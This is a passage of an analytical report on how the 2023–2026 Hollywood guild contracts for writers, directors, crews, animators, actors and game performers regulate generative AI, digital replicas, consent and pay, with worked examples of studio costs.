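The contract and copyright law differ even more in Example 1. The contract treats Writer A as the first writer of the whole screenplay, including any AI passages that A leaves unchanged. Copyright would cover A's revisions but not the underlying AI text. The studio, as the copyright holder, therefore pays full price for a script it only partly owns. This explains why the companies wanted a veto in paragraph D over any use that could harm the "copyrightability or exploitation of the work."

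The contract is sometimes stricter than copyright law about whose contributions count. Under the 2020 definitions, a director who makes "casual minor adjustments in dialogue" during filming does not become a writer, even though a person wrote those lines and they may add to what copyright protects.

### Pay and credit without a job guarantee

Article 72 governs what studios pay writers for work on AI text, but it doesn't require studios to hire a certain number of writers. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, studios were already seeking speed-ups before the 2023 talks, "piling more work onto fewer writers."

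For a high-budget film, a studio might once have bought an original screenplay, a rewrite and two polishes from four writers, which would cost $219,205 at the 2026 minimums. If the studio uses a program for the rewrite and polishes instead, it pays only the first writer, who gets $126,899, and saves $92,306. It hasn't underpaid anyone under paragraph C, because that paragraph protects writers who are given AI text, and the studio didn't hire the other three.

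The union's best reply is a staffing rule elsewhere in the 2023 contract. Once a studio has ordered a television season, it must generally staff the writers' room with at least three writers for six or fewer episodes, five for seven to 12, and six for 13 or more. Under paragraph B, AI is not a writer, so a program cannot fill one of these places, and the two provisions together protect jobs. The staffing rule does not apply if a single writer writes every episode, and it can't prevent studios from ordering fewer shows.

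Film writers have no such staffing rule and depend on weaker deterrents. Paragraph C removes the discount on a first human draft, and a studio that hires no writer at all may end up with a screenplay that anyone can copy. Neither deterrent gives much protection to the second or third writer on a project, whose work a program might replace without putting most of the script's copyright at risk.

The television definitions describe a writer as performing a "unique and indispensable function," and the companies agree not to circumvent the employment of writers. But this promise covers only abuse of the exemptions in the same paragraph, which let other employees make small changes such as cutting a script for time. An arbitrator would have to read the promise generously to apply it to a studio that generated its own rewrites.

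## Which directing and crew jobs must a person do?

The directors' contract makes it harder to replace people with software than the writers' contract does, because it specifies who must do the work. In 2023 the studios agreed that duties "customarily assigned" to members of the Directors Guild (DGA) must go to a person covered by the contract. They also acknowledged that generative AI (GAI) "does not constitute a person." The writers' contract uses the same phrase mainly to settle what counts as a script, and a studio can use software in place of a film's second and third writers without breaking that contract.

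DGA's *Memorandum of Agreement for Directors Guild of America Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023) includes the promise in a sideletter, a supplementary agreement attached to the main contract. Axios' *Hollywood attempts to set AI rules with DGA deal* (2023) called the deal the first labor agreement with specific language on AI.

### Whose duties, and which ones

The sideletter applies to two contracts. According to the DGA, the Basic Agreement covers directors, assistant directors and unit production managers (who run a production's budget and logistics), and the contract for live and taped programs covers directors, associate directors, stage managers and production associates. A studio therefore could not give an assistant director's duties to an accountant with a scheduling program, even though the accountant is human.

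The parties defined GAI in nearly the same words as the film actors did and excluded traditional AI, but the promise about duties does not depend on that definition. A studio would break that promise by replacing an assistant director with either ChatGPT or conventional scheduling software.

The word "customarily" ties the promise to past practice, which makes new tasks hard to classify. Telling actors where to move is clearly a director's duty, but writing prompts for a video generator was not a customary duty for anyone in 2023. The guild would argue that choosing the angle and movement of a shot is directing, whether the director instructs a camera operator or types a prompt. A studio could reply that prompting is a new task that never belonged to a DGA member. The guild's argument is stronger when the person writing the prompt makes decisions a director used to make on set, and weaker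 for technical work such as cleaning up the output.

The studios also promised only to *assign* the duties to a person. DGA (2026) went further when it announced the 2026 deal, telling members that their work "must continue to be performed by a person." If a program drafts a shooting schedule and the first assistant director corrects it, the studio has still assigned the duty to the assistant director. The sideletter allows for this, since it requires employees who use GAI to follow the employer's policies.

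The sideletter also does not set the number of people a production needs. If the scheduling program saves enough time for a production to manage with one fewer assistant director, the guild would need a separate staffing rule to object. The live and tape contract has such a rule for associate directors and stage managers, but the 2023 memorandum exempts streaming variety, game and similar shows in the lower of two budget tiers.

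### What consultation can stop

Under the sideletter, an employer's decision to use GAI "in connection with creative elements" is "subject to consultation" with the employee, but a studio that consults may still use the software. In its summary, the guild told members that employers could not use GAI in creative elements "without consultation." TheWrap's *2 Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried* reported that some members objected to those two words.

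Article 7 of the DGA's *Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023) requires an employer consulting a director to tell them about a creative proposal as soon as practicable and, if they are reasonably available, let them take part in the decision. The employer must consider the director's advice "in good faith" but may reject it. A studio that signs a contract for AI-generated backgrounds before telling the director has probably broken this rule.

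The same article gives directors stronger rights over some other decisions:

| Decision | Director's right |
|---|---|
| Using GAI in creative elements | Consultation |
| Choosing a second unit director | Consultation, then a choice from the employer's list of three if they disagree |
| Choosing the first assistant director on a feature film | The director selects, within the budget |
| Making a scripted stunt bigger or harder | The director's consent, which the director may not unreasonably withhold |

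The negotiators knew how to write a consent rule, so an arbitrator is unlikely to interpret "consultation" as requiring consent. As with writers, however, the employer may require a director to get its consent before using GAI, and it may reject a particular use. A director may therefore need the studio's permission to generate a skyline, but the studio only has to consult the director before generating one.

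Consultation still gives directors some influence in practice, though a first-time television director has much less than an established one. A director who learns of a plan early can propose an alternative, alert the guild or, with enough standing, threaten to leave.

The general consultation right in Article 7 also applies only from when the studio hires the director until the director delivers the director's cut, the director's own edited version of the film. A studio could therefore plan a film around generated scenes before hiring a director.

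### The 2026 additions

The 2023 sideletter was due to expire on June 30, 2026. In their new memorandum, AMPTP (2026) and the guild renewed all sideletters except where they expressly agreed otherwise, and TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reported that the AI sideletter was renewed. The studios also agreed to tell a director during employment negotiations whether and how they will use AI on the project. This helps with the timing problem, because the director can refuse the job or bargain for a personal veto before signing. Article 7 already required similar disclosure about the budget, the creative staff and any existing film the employer planned to use.

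The guild also won what it calls "Director's control over AI-generated footage." DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights*, a guide for television directors, says that a production's use of GAI "or any technology" does not weaken a director's existing creative rights. "In essence, 'footage is footage,'" it adds, and the director acts as the director whether a camera or a computer makes the images. *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2025) already listed the duty to consult on GAI, so the change is that the other rights now expressly cover generated material.

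"Control" probably overstates the director's power. If generated footage has the same status as filmed footage, the director has the same limited rights over both. For example, Article 7 allows someone other than the director to hold final cutting authority, so a producer could restore a generated shot that the director left out of the director's cut. The guild's guide to post-production, DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), at least requires the production to include the director when it sends later completed cuts to the studio, network or streaming service.

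Some of the older rights are hard to apply to generated scenes. Directors must be physically present for principal photography, the main period of filming, and may not direct remotely. An employer may not run separate shooting units at the same time if the director cannot be present at both. A generated scene has no set, so the sensible equivalent might be for the director to take part while someone writes the prompts and selects the results, but a studio could argue that no photography is taking place.

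The employers will also pay for a skills program, which Jackson Lewis describes as a way to help directors adapt to AI. The program fits the guild's approach because a member who can run a video generator is harder for studios to leave out when they use one, though it doesn't guarantee that member a job. The Miami Herald reported that studios must also notify the guild if they license directors' work to train a generative AI system.

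*Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nolan, the guild's president, praised the contract's "excellent language and guardrails" and said that it was now "down to the studios."

### Crew members and animators

A director's right to be consulted protects other workers only if the director takes their side. In June 2026 the Art Directors Guild criticized the director Martin Scorsese for comments supporting AI in film production (The Express Tribune, *Martin Scorsese criticised by Art Directors Guild over AI use in filmmaking*, 2026). Under the directors' contract, a studio could consult a director who is willing to use AI to generate set designs and have no obligation to the set designers.

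Directors have a small financial interest in the crew's jobs. Since 2024 a studio has had to pay a film director $5,000 a week, up to $50,000, for part-time work it requests before formal preparation begins. The studio owes this only if it is also employing people in at least three of four roles at the time: a unit production manager or line producer, a production designer, a visual effects supervisor, and a location manager or scout. If a studio used software instead of people to design the sets and find the locations, it would have people in two of these roles at most, and the director would lose the payment.

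The Art Directors Guild belongs to the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), which also represents camera, sound, lighting and costume workers. Production workers worry that studios will use AI to replace them rather than just assist them, according to Duke University. Under IATSE's 2024 contract with the studios, an employer may tell crew members to use AI, but those who write prompts or oversee the system as part of their jobs remain covered by the contract. The union says an employer may not require anyone to provide prompts in a way that displaces another covered employee.

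The first of these rules prevents a studio from treating prompting as a new, nonunion job. It preserves the remaining worker's wages and benefits, though one illustrator with an image generator may now do what four did before. The displacement rule is meant to address that, but it is hard to use. When a supervisor asks for the prompts, nobody has lost a job yet, and the studio can blame later cuts on the budget. An employee who refuses also takes a risk, because arbitrators generally expect workers to follow an order and file a grievance afterward. The rule also limits only what an employer may require, so it doesn't clearly cover an employee who volunteers or an outside vendor.

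The Animation Guild, an IATSE local that represents animation artists and writers, ratified a contract in December 2024. The contract's main AI protections are notice and consultation. An artist whose employer requires them to use generative AI can ask to discuss alternatives, but the employer decides. Animators had campaigned for firm protection against losing their jobs to AI and did not get it. Some members of the guild's negotiating committee publicly opposed the deal for that reason.

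Animators are more exposed to replacement by AI than directors are. A film can have only one director at a time, with a few exceptions such as established teams, so replacing the director would be obvious. But an animation studio can cut its background painters from ten to six without abolishing the job.

### Rules written for people in Canada

The Directors Guild of Canada has an agreement with the Canadian Media Producers Association (CMPA) for 2026 to 2028. The agreement's schedule for directors, published by the CMPA, defines the role much as the American contract does but lists no article on AI. It calls for consulting the director in "all creative phases" and allows only one director at a time. The producer has the final decision on all business and creative matters.

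A Canadian clause shows why the American guild wanted the sentence about GAI and persons. It provides that "no person" may perform a second unit director's duties unless the producer has engaged them under the agreement. This stops a producer from giving the work to a friend but, read literally, not from using a program, because a program is not a person. A Canadian arbitrator might still find that the clause assumes a human will do the job, but the American guild has an express promise.

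### A car chase generated overnight

Suppose the script for an hour-long American television episode includes a car chase. The production has scheduled it for a second unit, a smaller crew that films action or scenery while the director works elsewhere with the main cast. One evening a producer has a visual effects employee generate the chase instead, and by morning 40 shots are finished.

The producer has probably broken the consultation rule. A studio might say that the director was asleep and so not "reasonably available," but waiting until morning would have done little harm, and Article 7 also provides that "in no case" may anyone make a creative decision about the production without consulting the director.

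It is harder to say who directed the chase. Article 7 reserves directing, "as the term direct is generally known in the motion picture industry," for the director assigned to the picture. If the effects employee chose the camera angles and the pace of the action, the guild can argue that someone outside the contract directed the sequence. If the employee typed one sentence and accepted the result, nobody directed it in the ordinary sense. The program can't be the director, because the studios agreed that GAI is not a person.

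The guild's better argument in that case is that the studio had to assign someone to direct the chase and did not. The schedule is useful evidence because, according to the DGA guide to preparation, the production must tell the director before principal photography what the second unit will shoot. There should therefore be a record that the chase was second unit work. The studio would answer that effects artists have always made shots that no unit filmed. That defense would be much stronger if the production had planned the chase as a visual effect from the start, so careful studios will plan such scenes that way in future.

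The studio could also have generated the chase lawfully and still hired almost nobody. If it had consulted the episode's director, and the director had planned the shots and chosen among the results, a covered person would have done the directing. Article 7 gives the director a say in who directs a second unit, but it doesn't require a separate second unit director if the episode's director does the work. There would have been no crew to call and no traffic to hold back, so the studio would have had no such duties to assign to a second unit assistant director. The camera crew would have had to rely on IATSE's displacement rule, which would apply only if the effects employee worked under that contract and had objected to writing the prompts.

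The director might have a veto over the size of the chase. If the program turned a two-car pursuit into a 12-car pileup, the guild could invoke the rule that an employer needs the director's consent to make a scripted stunt bigger. The clause covers a stunt's "magnitude" as well as its difficulty and does not mention safety. So although a studio would reply that the rule is about danger and that nobody was driving, a generated pileup is arguably still a bigger stunt if generated footage is treated like filmed footage.

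## What does a screen actor consent to when a digital replica is made or used?

A studio only has to consult the director before it generates a scene, but it usually needs an actor's permission to put a digital copy of that actor in one. The basic rules are in the memorandum SAG-AFTRA signed with the studios in December 2023, and they cover "motion pictures," which include television and streaming shows. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes made by the deal the actors ratified that June.

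An actor may face four separate requests:

| Request | When the studio may ask | Must it describe the use? | Minimum pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| To scan the actor | At hiring or later, with 48 hours' notice of the scan where possible | No | Work time, or usually a day's pay if the actor isn't otherwise working |
| To use the replica in the same production | At hiring or later | Yes | The daily rate for each day the actor would have worked |
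| To use it anywhere else | After hiring, with one exception | Yes | The day performer rate |
| To alter a recorded performance | At hiring or later | Yes | None |

### Which copies count

An employment-based digital replica is a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made in connection with a job on a particular production. It portrays the performer in footage or sound they did not perform. The 2023 definition also required the performer's "physical participation," such as standing in a scanning rig.

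An independently created digital replica appears in a production that hasn't employed the actor in that role. It must play a character and give the clear impression of being a real and recognizable performer.

A copy built from an actor's ordinary footage on the same film did not fit well as either an "employment-based" or an "independently created" replica. The actor had a job on the film, so the copy was not independently created, but a studio could argue that the actor had not physically participated in making it. The union could answer that acting in front of a camera is participation. The 2026 deal settles the point in the union's favor by classing a replica made without a scan as employment-based, with the same protections.

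The notice rule still fits these replicas badly, because the 48 hours are counted back from when the studio needs the performer's "services" to create the replica. If the studio already has the footage, it needs no further services. In that case, the actor's protection is the right to refuse the use and to be paid for it.

In performance capture, computers track an actor's expressions and movements and transfer them to a digital character, such as an ape or an alien. The 2023 agreement brought these actors into the main film contract but excluded their work from its section on replicas and alteration. A studio would apparently not need consent under that section to reuse the recorded movements in a new scene.

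It is also unclear how the 2023 deal covers scans made before it. SAG-AFTRA told members in its *FAQs on AI* that the new rules would apply to "any use going forward," but the employment-based rules cover only contracts signed after a start date about three months after ratification. For an older scan, the union would do better to rely on the rules for independently created replicas, which could cover it because they exclude only replicas made under the new employment-based section. Those rules apply to any production that began filming after the same start date and did not employ the actor in the role.

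### Before the scan

A studio that hires an actor for one day on a feature film and wants to scan the actor must give notice at least 48 hours before the scan. If it hires the actor less than 48 hours before the scan, it must give notice at the time of hiring.

The producer must also get consent that is "clear and conspicuous." The union's FAQ defines this as wording that an actor can reasonably understand and that draws attention to what it covers, for instance through capitals or bold type. The actor must also sign or initial the clause separately, or sign a separate document.

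This rule targets standard contract language that gave studios an actor's "simulated likeness and voice." The union had long maintained that such language was void but had no arbitration ruling to support it. The 2023 terms make that argument much easier. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) tells background actors that a voucher with the old phrase does not give valid consent unless the producer also followed the contract's procedure.

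A studio doesn't have to describe what a replica will do when it asks an actor to consent to a scan. It can scan the actor first and work out the scenes later, as long as it then gets consent to use the replica. Under the 2026 deal, a producer must also have an "articulable business reason" when it asks to scan someone, but it doesn't have to volunteer that reason during hiring.

That requirement should discourage a studio from scanning an entire cast out of habit. It probably won't stop many individual scans, since any producer can give a business reason such as "we may need the clerk for reshoots." The union could still demand the reason in a grievance, and a producer who had none would have broken the contract even if the actor had signed.

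The studio owns the replica. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), the consent rules work like the older rules on film clips, which limit how an employer may use material it owns. The 2023 section gives the actor no right to withdraw consent, and it doesn't require the studio to delete the replica when the film is finished.

### Use in the same film

The studio needs a second consent to use the actor's replica in new footage or sound. It may put both consents in the original employment contract, so the actor can sign them at the same time, but the second must contain a "reasonably specific description of the intended use."

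A clause allowing the studio to use the replica "in the film as needed" should fail this test because it doesn't describe how the replica will be used. A clause stating that the replica will cross the lobby in four numbered scenes and speak the lines in the attached pages should pass. Disputes are likely over descriptions such as "additional hotel scenes," which identify the setting but not what the replica will do there.

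The union told members that the word "reasonably" does not let producers avoid giving details, and that an arbitrator would require a specific description. This is too confident, because the word has to allow some detail to be missing, especially when the studio asks before the script is final. Actors are better protected by the rule that consent covers only the use described. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) advises that the producer has to ask again if the planned use changes. A studio that describes the use narrowly may therefore need several consents, but if its description is vague, it risks finding out after the film is finished that it never had valid consent.

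A studio doesn't need consent if the footage or sound remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded." The same exemption applies when a studio alters a performance without creating a new one. The "and/or" favors studios because it suggests that matching just the script, the performance or the recording is enough. If the clerk improvised a line on set, the studio could argue that it needs no permission to restore the scripted line.

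Before 2026, it was also unclear which version of the script "as scripted" referred to. Suppose the clerk filmed the line "He left an hour ago," and the writers later changed it to "I helped him leave." The studio could have argued that the new line was "as scripted," even though it turned an innocent witness into an accomplice. Under the new deal, "scripted" refers only to a script the studio gave the performer on or before the last day they performed the scene, so a later rewrite doesn't count.

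Studios' one remaining argument for small rewrites is that the 2023 contract separately exempts "an adjustment in dialogue or narration" made in postproduction. The phrase appears in a list with noise reduction, continuity and similar repairs, so an arbitrator would probably allow a studio to correct a street name but not to add a confession.

### Changes that need no consent

The rest of that list covers what SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* calls the freedom to "fix it in post." A studio may alter footage or sound without consent for purposes such as:

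- cosmetics and wardrobe
- timing, speed, continuity and clarity
- pitch or tone
- visual effects, sound effects and filters
- broadcasters' content standards, if the change meets a stricter standard
- a film rating, if the change is meant to reach a wider audience
- sale to a particular market, such as replacing dialogue about a plane crash for an airline

The exemption for standards and ratings lets a studio cover an actor up to get a milder rating, but not make a scene more explicit. The replica rules leave in place an older section of the contract on consent to nudity. The 2026 deal adds that a producer may not use a minor's replica to show the minor nude or in simulated sex.

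"Cosmetics" and "pitch or tone" are the vaguest items. Removing a blemish is plainly cosmetic. Giving the clerk a different nose for the whole film also changes only appearance, but the union could argue that it alters the actor's likeness. Similarly, raising a voice slightly to match another recording is different from making a calm delivery sound frightened, but an editor could call both changes of tone.

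The replica-use rules exempt two uses because studios were already making them before 2023. A studio may use a replica to depict an activity that would put a person at serious risk of death or injury, or to show a character whom viewers can't recognize as the performer, such as someone in a mask. A studio could therefore have the clerk's replica fall from the hotel roof without getting the actor's consent to that use or paying for the fall, though it would still need the actor's agreement to a scan.

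The 2023 contract let a studio use a replica without the actor's consent to make the actor appear to speak another language, on the ground that the older contracts already permitted dubbing. The union defended this at the time as standard practice. From July 1, 2027, a studio will need the actor's consent for this use, but only on productions that start principal photography on or after that date. A film that starts shooting in June 2027 and opens in 2028 can still use a replica to make its lead actor speak French without the actor's consent.

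### A sequel, a game or someone else's film

An actor has the most control when the studio wants to use the replica outside the original production. For a sequel, a game or an advertisement, the studio must get new written consent, with its own description of the intended use, and bargain separately over the fee. It may not get this consent when it first hires the actor.

The exception is for a group of projects that the studio has specifically identified, such as a trilogy. The studio may ask for consent to all of them at the start if it describes the intended use in each. Consent for a later film is valid only if the actor also has a job on that film or has died before production on it begins. So while the actor who plays the clerk is alive, the studio can't hire them for the first film only and have the replica play the part in the second.

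For a series, the union says a producer has to identify each episode and describe what the replica will do in it, which is hard when later episodes haven't been written.

According to SAG-AFTRA, a replica made for one production remains employment-based, and subject to the same rules, even if another studio obtains it. The rules for independently created replicas apply when, for example, an actor has a replica made and licenses it to a studio for a film the actor isn't working on. The studio also needs signed consent with a reasonably specific description in this case. Under the 2023 terms, it had to bargain with the actor and make benefit contributions on any fee, but there was no minimum fee. The 2026 deal sets the minimum at the day performer rate and requires residuals, the payments actors receive when a production is reused, wherever a human performance would have earned them.

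The minimum pay for a replica may be very low, even for a large part. In the original film, the studio must count the days the actor would have worked. The 2023 rule for other productions makes the "day performer rate" the floor for bargaining but does not require that count, and the new floor for independently created replicas uses the same rate. Because a studio could argue that it owes only one day's minimum, now $1,283, for a replica that plays a leading role, the actor's ability to refuse is worth much more than the minimum.

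### The First Amendment exception

A producer doesn't need consent for an independently created replica if the First Amendment would protect the use. The contract's examples are comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudramas, and historical or biographical works. The exception doesn't apply to employment-based replicas, so a studio that scans an actor for a drama can't rely on it to use the scan in a parody without consent.

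The definition excludes a replica that appears as the actor rather than as a character. A documentary that recreates a dead star giving an interview would therefore not need consent under these rules, even if the exception did not cover it. The exception matters when a replica plays a role, such as a well-known comedian's replica playing a president in a satire.

Docudramas could be a harder case, because the contract exempts their use of a replica only when the First Amendment would protect it. If a producer cast an actor's replica as a historical general simply because the actor's fee was too high, the producer might claim the exemption by calling the work a docudrama, but would still have to defend using that actor's face. A labor arbitrator might then have to decide a constitutional question.

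### Who consents after death

Consent an actor gives while alive continues after death "unless explicitly limited otherwise," so an actor who wants it to end at death has to write that into the consent. The studio may still use the replica only as the consent describes, so permission for four lobby scenes doesn't cover a sequel.

If the studio needs new consent after the actor dies, it must ask the authorized representative who holds the actor's rights, usually the estate. If nobody can identify or find that representative, the union decides. Members asked why the union should have this power and why consent shouldn't expire instead. The union answered that without the rule, little would stop a producer who couldn't find the family from using the replica, since state laws protect a dead performer's likeness only weakly in films.

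That is a good reason to require someone's permission, but it doesn't explain why the union should be the one to give it. Barring the use when no representative could be found would protect the actor's wishes at least as well. The union said it would first make sure the producer had exhausted all reasonable ways of finding the representative, and that it expected to set up a system for members to leave instructions.

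### Background actors

Background actors, or extras, have their own version of these rules, with the same notice period. The studio must get a separate signature on the employment paperwork or voucher. It can't obtain consent for use in another production as part of the initial hiring, because the exception for trilogies doesn't cover background actors. The contract also excludes "tiling," which fills a frame by repeating footage of the same small crowd, from these rules.

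The main difference is pay. If the studio scans a background actor on a day without other work, it pays the actor a day's wage, which is $231 until June 2027. That payment also covers the replica's use as an extra in the same film, however many scenes it appears in. If the replica is used in a principal role, the studio must pay the day performer minimum for each day the role would have taken, which comes to $2,566 for two days. A studio that alters an extra's lips to add a line of dialogue must also upgrade the actor to a day performer.

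Two limits are meant to keep studios from replacing background actors with replicas. A studio may not use a replica to "circumvent the engagement of that background actor." It also may not use replicas instead of people to meet the contract's coverage numbers, which set how many extras per day the union's terms cover. The 2023 agreement set these numbers at 25 for a television show and 85 for a film. Hochfeld (2026), in *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract*, reports that the television number has risen to 26.

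The coverage rule is easier to enforce because the union can count the background actors on set. But if a scene needs a crowd of 500, the studio must hire people for only the first 85 places, and replicas of consenting extras could fill many of the other 415. The union assured members in its FAQ that a producer could not use a replica to avoid hiring someone for a week, but a background actor booked by the day would struggle to prove that a week's work was ever available.

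### What the hotel clerk earns

Suppose the actor playing the clerk works one day, and the replica then plays scenes that would have taken the actor three more. The studio must pay the actor's daily rate or the contract minimum, whichever is higher, for each of those three days. The minimum is $1,283 a day from July 2026 to June 2027, according to AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026). SAGindie's *NOTICE* (2026) gives the studio's pension and health contribution as 22% from September 6, 2026. The second column shows an actor who has negotiated $3,000 a day.

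| | Minimum rate | $3,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| One day in person | $1,283 | $3,000 |
| Three days by replica | $3,849 | $9,000 |
| **Actor's pay** | **$5,132** | **$12,000** |
| Pension and health contributions | $1,129 | $2,640 |
| **Cost to the studio** | **$6,261** | **$14,640** |

If the scan took place during the day on set, it counts as work time and the studio owes no separate fee. If the studio brought the actor in on another day that wasn't already paid, it owes one more day's pay, for a total of $5,132 + $1,283 = $6,415 at the minimum rate. If the studio scheduled a scan of up to four hours around the actor's other commitments, it owes only half a day's pay for the scan.

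The actor also earns residuals on the replica's scenes if they stay in the film. If the residuals formula depends on time or salary, the studio adds the replica's days to the actor's own, up to any limit on the pay used in the formula.

At minimum rates, the studio saves nothing on wages by hiring the clerk for one day instead of a week. The weekly minimum is $4,456, which is $676 less than the actor's pay in the table. The rule was written with this substitution in mind, since its own example is a performer hired for a day in a role that would once have gone to a weekly performer.

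The studio can still save money in other ways. When it estimates the replica's days, it leaves out overtime, meal periods and the idle days between scenes that it might have had to pay a human for. It also avoids paying to run a set. These savings can easily exceed three days of an actor's wages, so the formula protects the actor's basic pay while still leaving the studio a financial reason to use a replica.

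The producer also makes the estimate, and must do so in good faith using "objective criteria." A shooting schedule or a count of script pages would be a sensible basis. If the producer decides that the scenes would have taken two days instead of three, the clerk loses $1,283. An actor who never sees the schedule may not know there is anything to dispute.

### When the studio owes nothing extra

The clerk gets the extra $3,849 because a one-day contract wouldn't have covered the additional scenes. If the original pay would have covered them, the studio owes nothing more. For example, an actor with a "major role" in a one-hour television episode receives at least $11,290, calculated from eight days' pay. If that actor works for three days and the replica does the equivalent of another three, the eight days' pay already covers all six. The same applies to a series regular whose contract would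 have included the work, or an actor hired by the week whose replica fills the remaining days.

The studio also doesn't pay more when it uses the replica in a scene that the actor performed in person. In the contract's example, the studio films an actor in the front seat of a car and uses the replica to move the actor to the back seat. That seems fair for a change of seat, but less fair if the replica adds two minutes of new dialogue to a scene in which the actor said one word. The studio would usually need the actor's consent for that, though, and the actor could ask for a fee.

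The third exception is for actors employed under Schedule F, the part of the contract for film performers on large flat fees. The fee covers both the scan and the use of the replica in that film. The studio needs the actor's consent to use the replica in another film. The contract doesn't require additional payment for that use, but the actor can demand payment in exchange for consent.

### Strikes, storage and sale

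A producer could weaken a strike by using an actor's replica while the actor refuses to work. In 2024, the union told members that consent given before a strike would remain valid during it, but only for what the actor had already approved. The 2026 deal bars producers from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The new wording seems to cover approved uses too, because a use that "requires" consent can be one the actor has already agreed to. A studio could try to argue that it no longer needed consent once the actor had signed. But that reading would give the new rule little effect, since a studio without consent couldn't use the replica anyway. Exempt changes, such as cleaning up a voice recording, can continue during a strike. If only the writers strike, the protection may not apply, because actors whose own contract is still in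 force may have no right to refuse work.

The 2023 agreement had no rules on how to store a replica. A producer must now limit access to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized use or copying. The producer also can't use a performer's fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the production, except in security systems such as a door lock. "Commercially reasonable" lets a producer weigh the cost of protection, so a theft wouldn't by itself prove that the producer had broken the rule.

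A replica may also outlast the company that made it. In 2024 the union maintained that a buyer would inherit the duty to get consent, though it conceded in its FAQ that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. Under the 2026 deal, the original producer stays responsible after a transfer unless the buyer promises in writing to follow the replica rules and accept arbitration, and the union approves the buyer's finances. The union has 21 days to respond and can't unreasonably withhold approval. A solvent seller therefore has a strong reason to get the promise. The rule helps less if the seller is bankrupt, because a claim against a bankrupt seller is worth little.

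### Can an actor afford to refuse?

All of these consents are weaker if refusing means losing the job. The union says in its FAQ that a producer can decline to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica. It argues that producers could always choose whom to hire and had already made scans a condition of employment, but were "less open about it." Actors now learn about the scan in advance and can decide whether they still want the part.

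Advance notice is better than finding out on set, but it is mostly a right to information. A star can strike out the clause and keep the role, while an actor playing a hotel clerk is competing with many others who will sign. A background actor paid $231 a day has even less bargaining power. The 2026 deal doesn't change this, because a producer with a business reason for the scan may still hire someone else if an actor refuses.

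An actor who has already signed a contract when the studio first mentions a scan is in a stronger position to refuse, because the studio needs consent and may still have to pay what it guaranteed. This gives studios a reason to ask at hiring, and they are allowed to do so for the scan itself and for use of the replica in the same film.

They generally may not do so for other productions, so the objection is much weaker there. By the time the studio asks to put the clerk in a sequel, the actor already has the original job and may have finished it. An actor who refuses loses the new fee and perhaps some goodwill. This rule addresses the complaint about "fictional consent" that the union's negotiator, Crabtree-Ireland, made during the 2023 talks.

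The union could have sought a rule that stops producers from rejecting actors for refusing a scan, much as the writers' contract stops companies from requiring writers to use ChatGPT. It would be hard to enforce, because casting is subjective and a producer can always say that another actor was better. Stricter limits on replicas might also push studios toward synthetic performers, which don't have to be paid. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, Crabtree-Ireland says that when a producer cites safety as a reason to use a synthetic performer, the union will ask why a member's replica couldn't do the job.

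## How do contracts for games, advertising and other countries treat replicas?

Under the film rule, a producer must describe the intended use of a replica in advance. A replica in a film performs written scenes, and its performance is fixed once the film is finished. The rule fits badly when a game company connects a copy of an actor's voice to a chatbot, because the character can keep answering players for years after release with words that nobody wrote, recorded or approved.

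Game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) reported that SAG-AFTRA suspended the strike in June 2025 and announced a deal with companies including Electronic Arts, Activision and Disney Character Voices. In July, 95.04% of voting members approved it, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* (2025). The contract runs until October 31, 2028.

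### Which copies count in a game

The game contract covers two kinds of digital replica, both made primarily from work the performer did under that contract. A vocal digital replica can generate new speech in a specific performer's voice. A visual digital replica can generate new performances with the performer's likeness, but only in "scripted cinematic content," such as the film-like scenes between stretches of play. The visual category therefore does little for an actor whose captured movements are used to make a character run and fight during play.

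In both cases the result must be "objectively identifiable" as the performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a law firm's account of the ratified contract, says the contract doesn't define the phrase and appears to exempt unidentifiable copies. The union's summary adds that a performer can be identifiable "in the role of a character." That should help an actor who voices a goblin, because players may know the goblin's voice without knowing the actor's. It doesn't help actors if a company blends their recordings until no single voice is recognizable.

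The replica must also perform "in lieu of" the actor. SAG-AFTRA tried to remove those words in the May 2025 talks. Its *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) warned that employers had long made expressive characters without actors and could therefore argue that a replica wasn't replacing anyone. The phrase remains in the ratified contract.

An independently created replica comes from other material, such as a podcast interview, or from a prompt containing the performer's name. The performer must have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years. Employers need consent for these replicas too, but a minimum fee applies only to real-time generation. The boundary between the categories therefore affects pay, but it is unclear. According to Davis+Gilbert, even a "de minimis" use of recordings from covered game work moves a copy into the better-paid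 category, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on what the replica was "primarily" made from.

Prompts leave another gap because a company could type a character's name instead of the actor's and still get the actor's voice. The union proposed covering anything a company intentionally generated that was identifiable as a performer, whatever the prompt, but the final definition still refers to the performer's name. In SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), a copy of the employers' closing offer from May 2025, the companies promise only to follow applicable law for replicas outside the definitions.

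### Consent to lines nobody has written

Real-time generation means that a replica produces spoken dialogue while someone plays the released game. Lines that the company generates during production and stores in the game don't count, even if AI wrote every one. The union also wanted the term to cover monster noises and grunts, but the final definition covers only "voiced dialogue."

The contract handles the missing script by having the performer consent to the function instead of the lines. The request must be in writing, with its own signature or initials, and must disclose whether the replica will generate speech in real time. According to Slator, it must also give:

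- the game's genre
- whether it is based on an existing work
- whether the performer is returning to an earlier role
- the size of the role
- whether the content is sexual or violent, or involves slurs

The employer must also give a "reasonably specific description" of the use, which might cover the type of character and the kind of dialogue.

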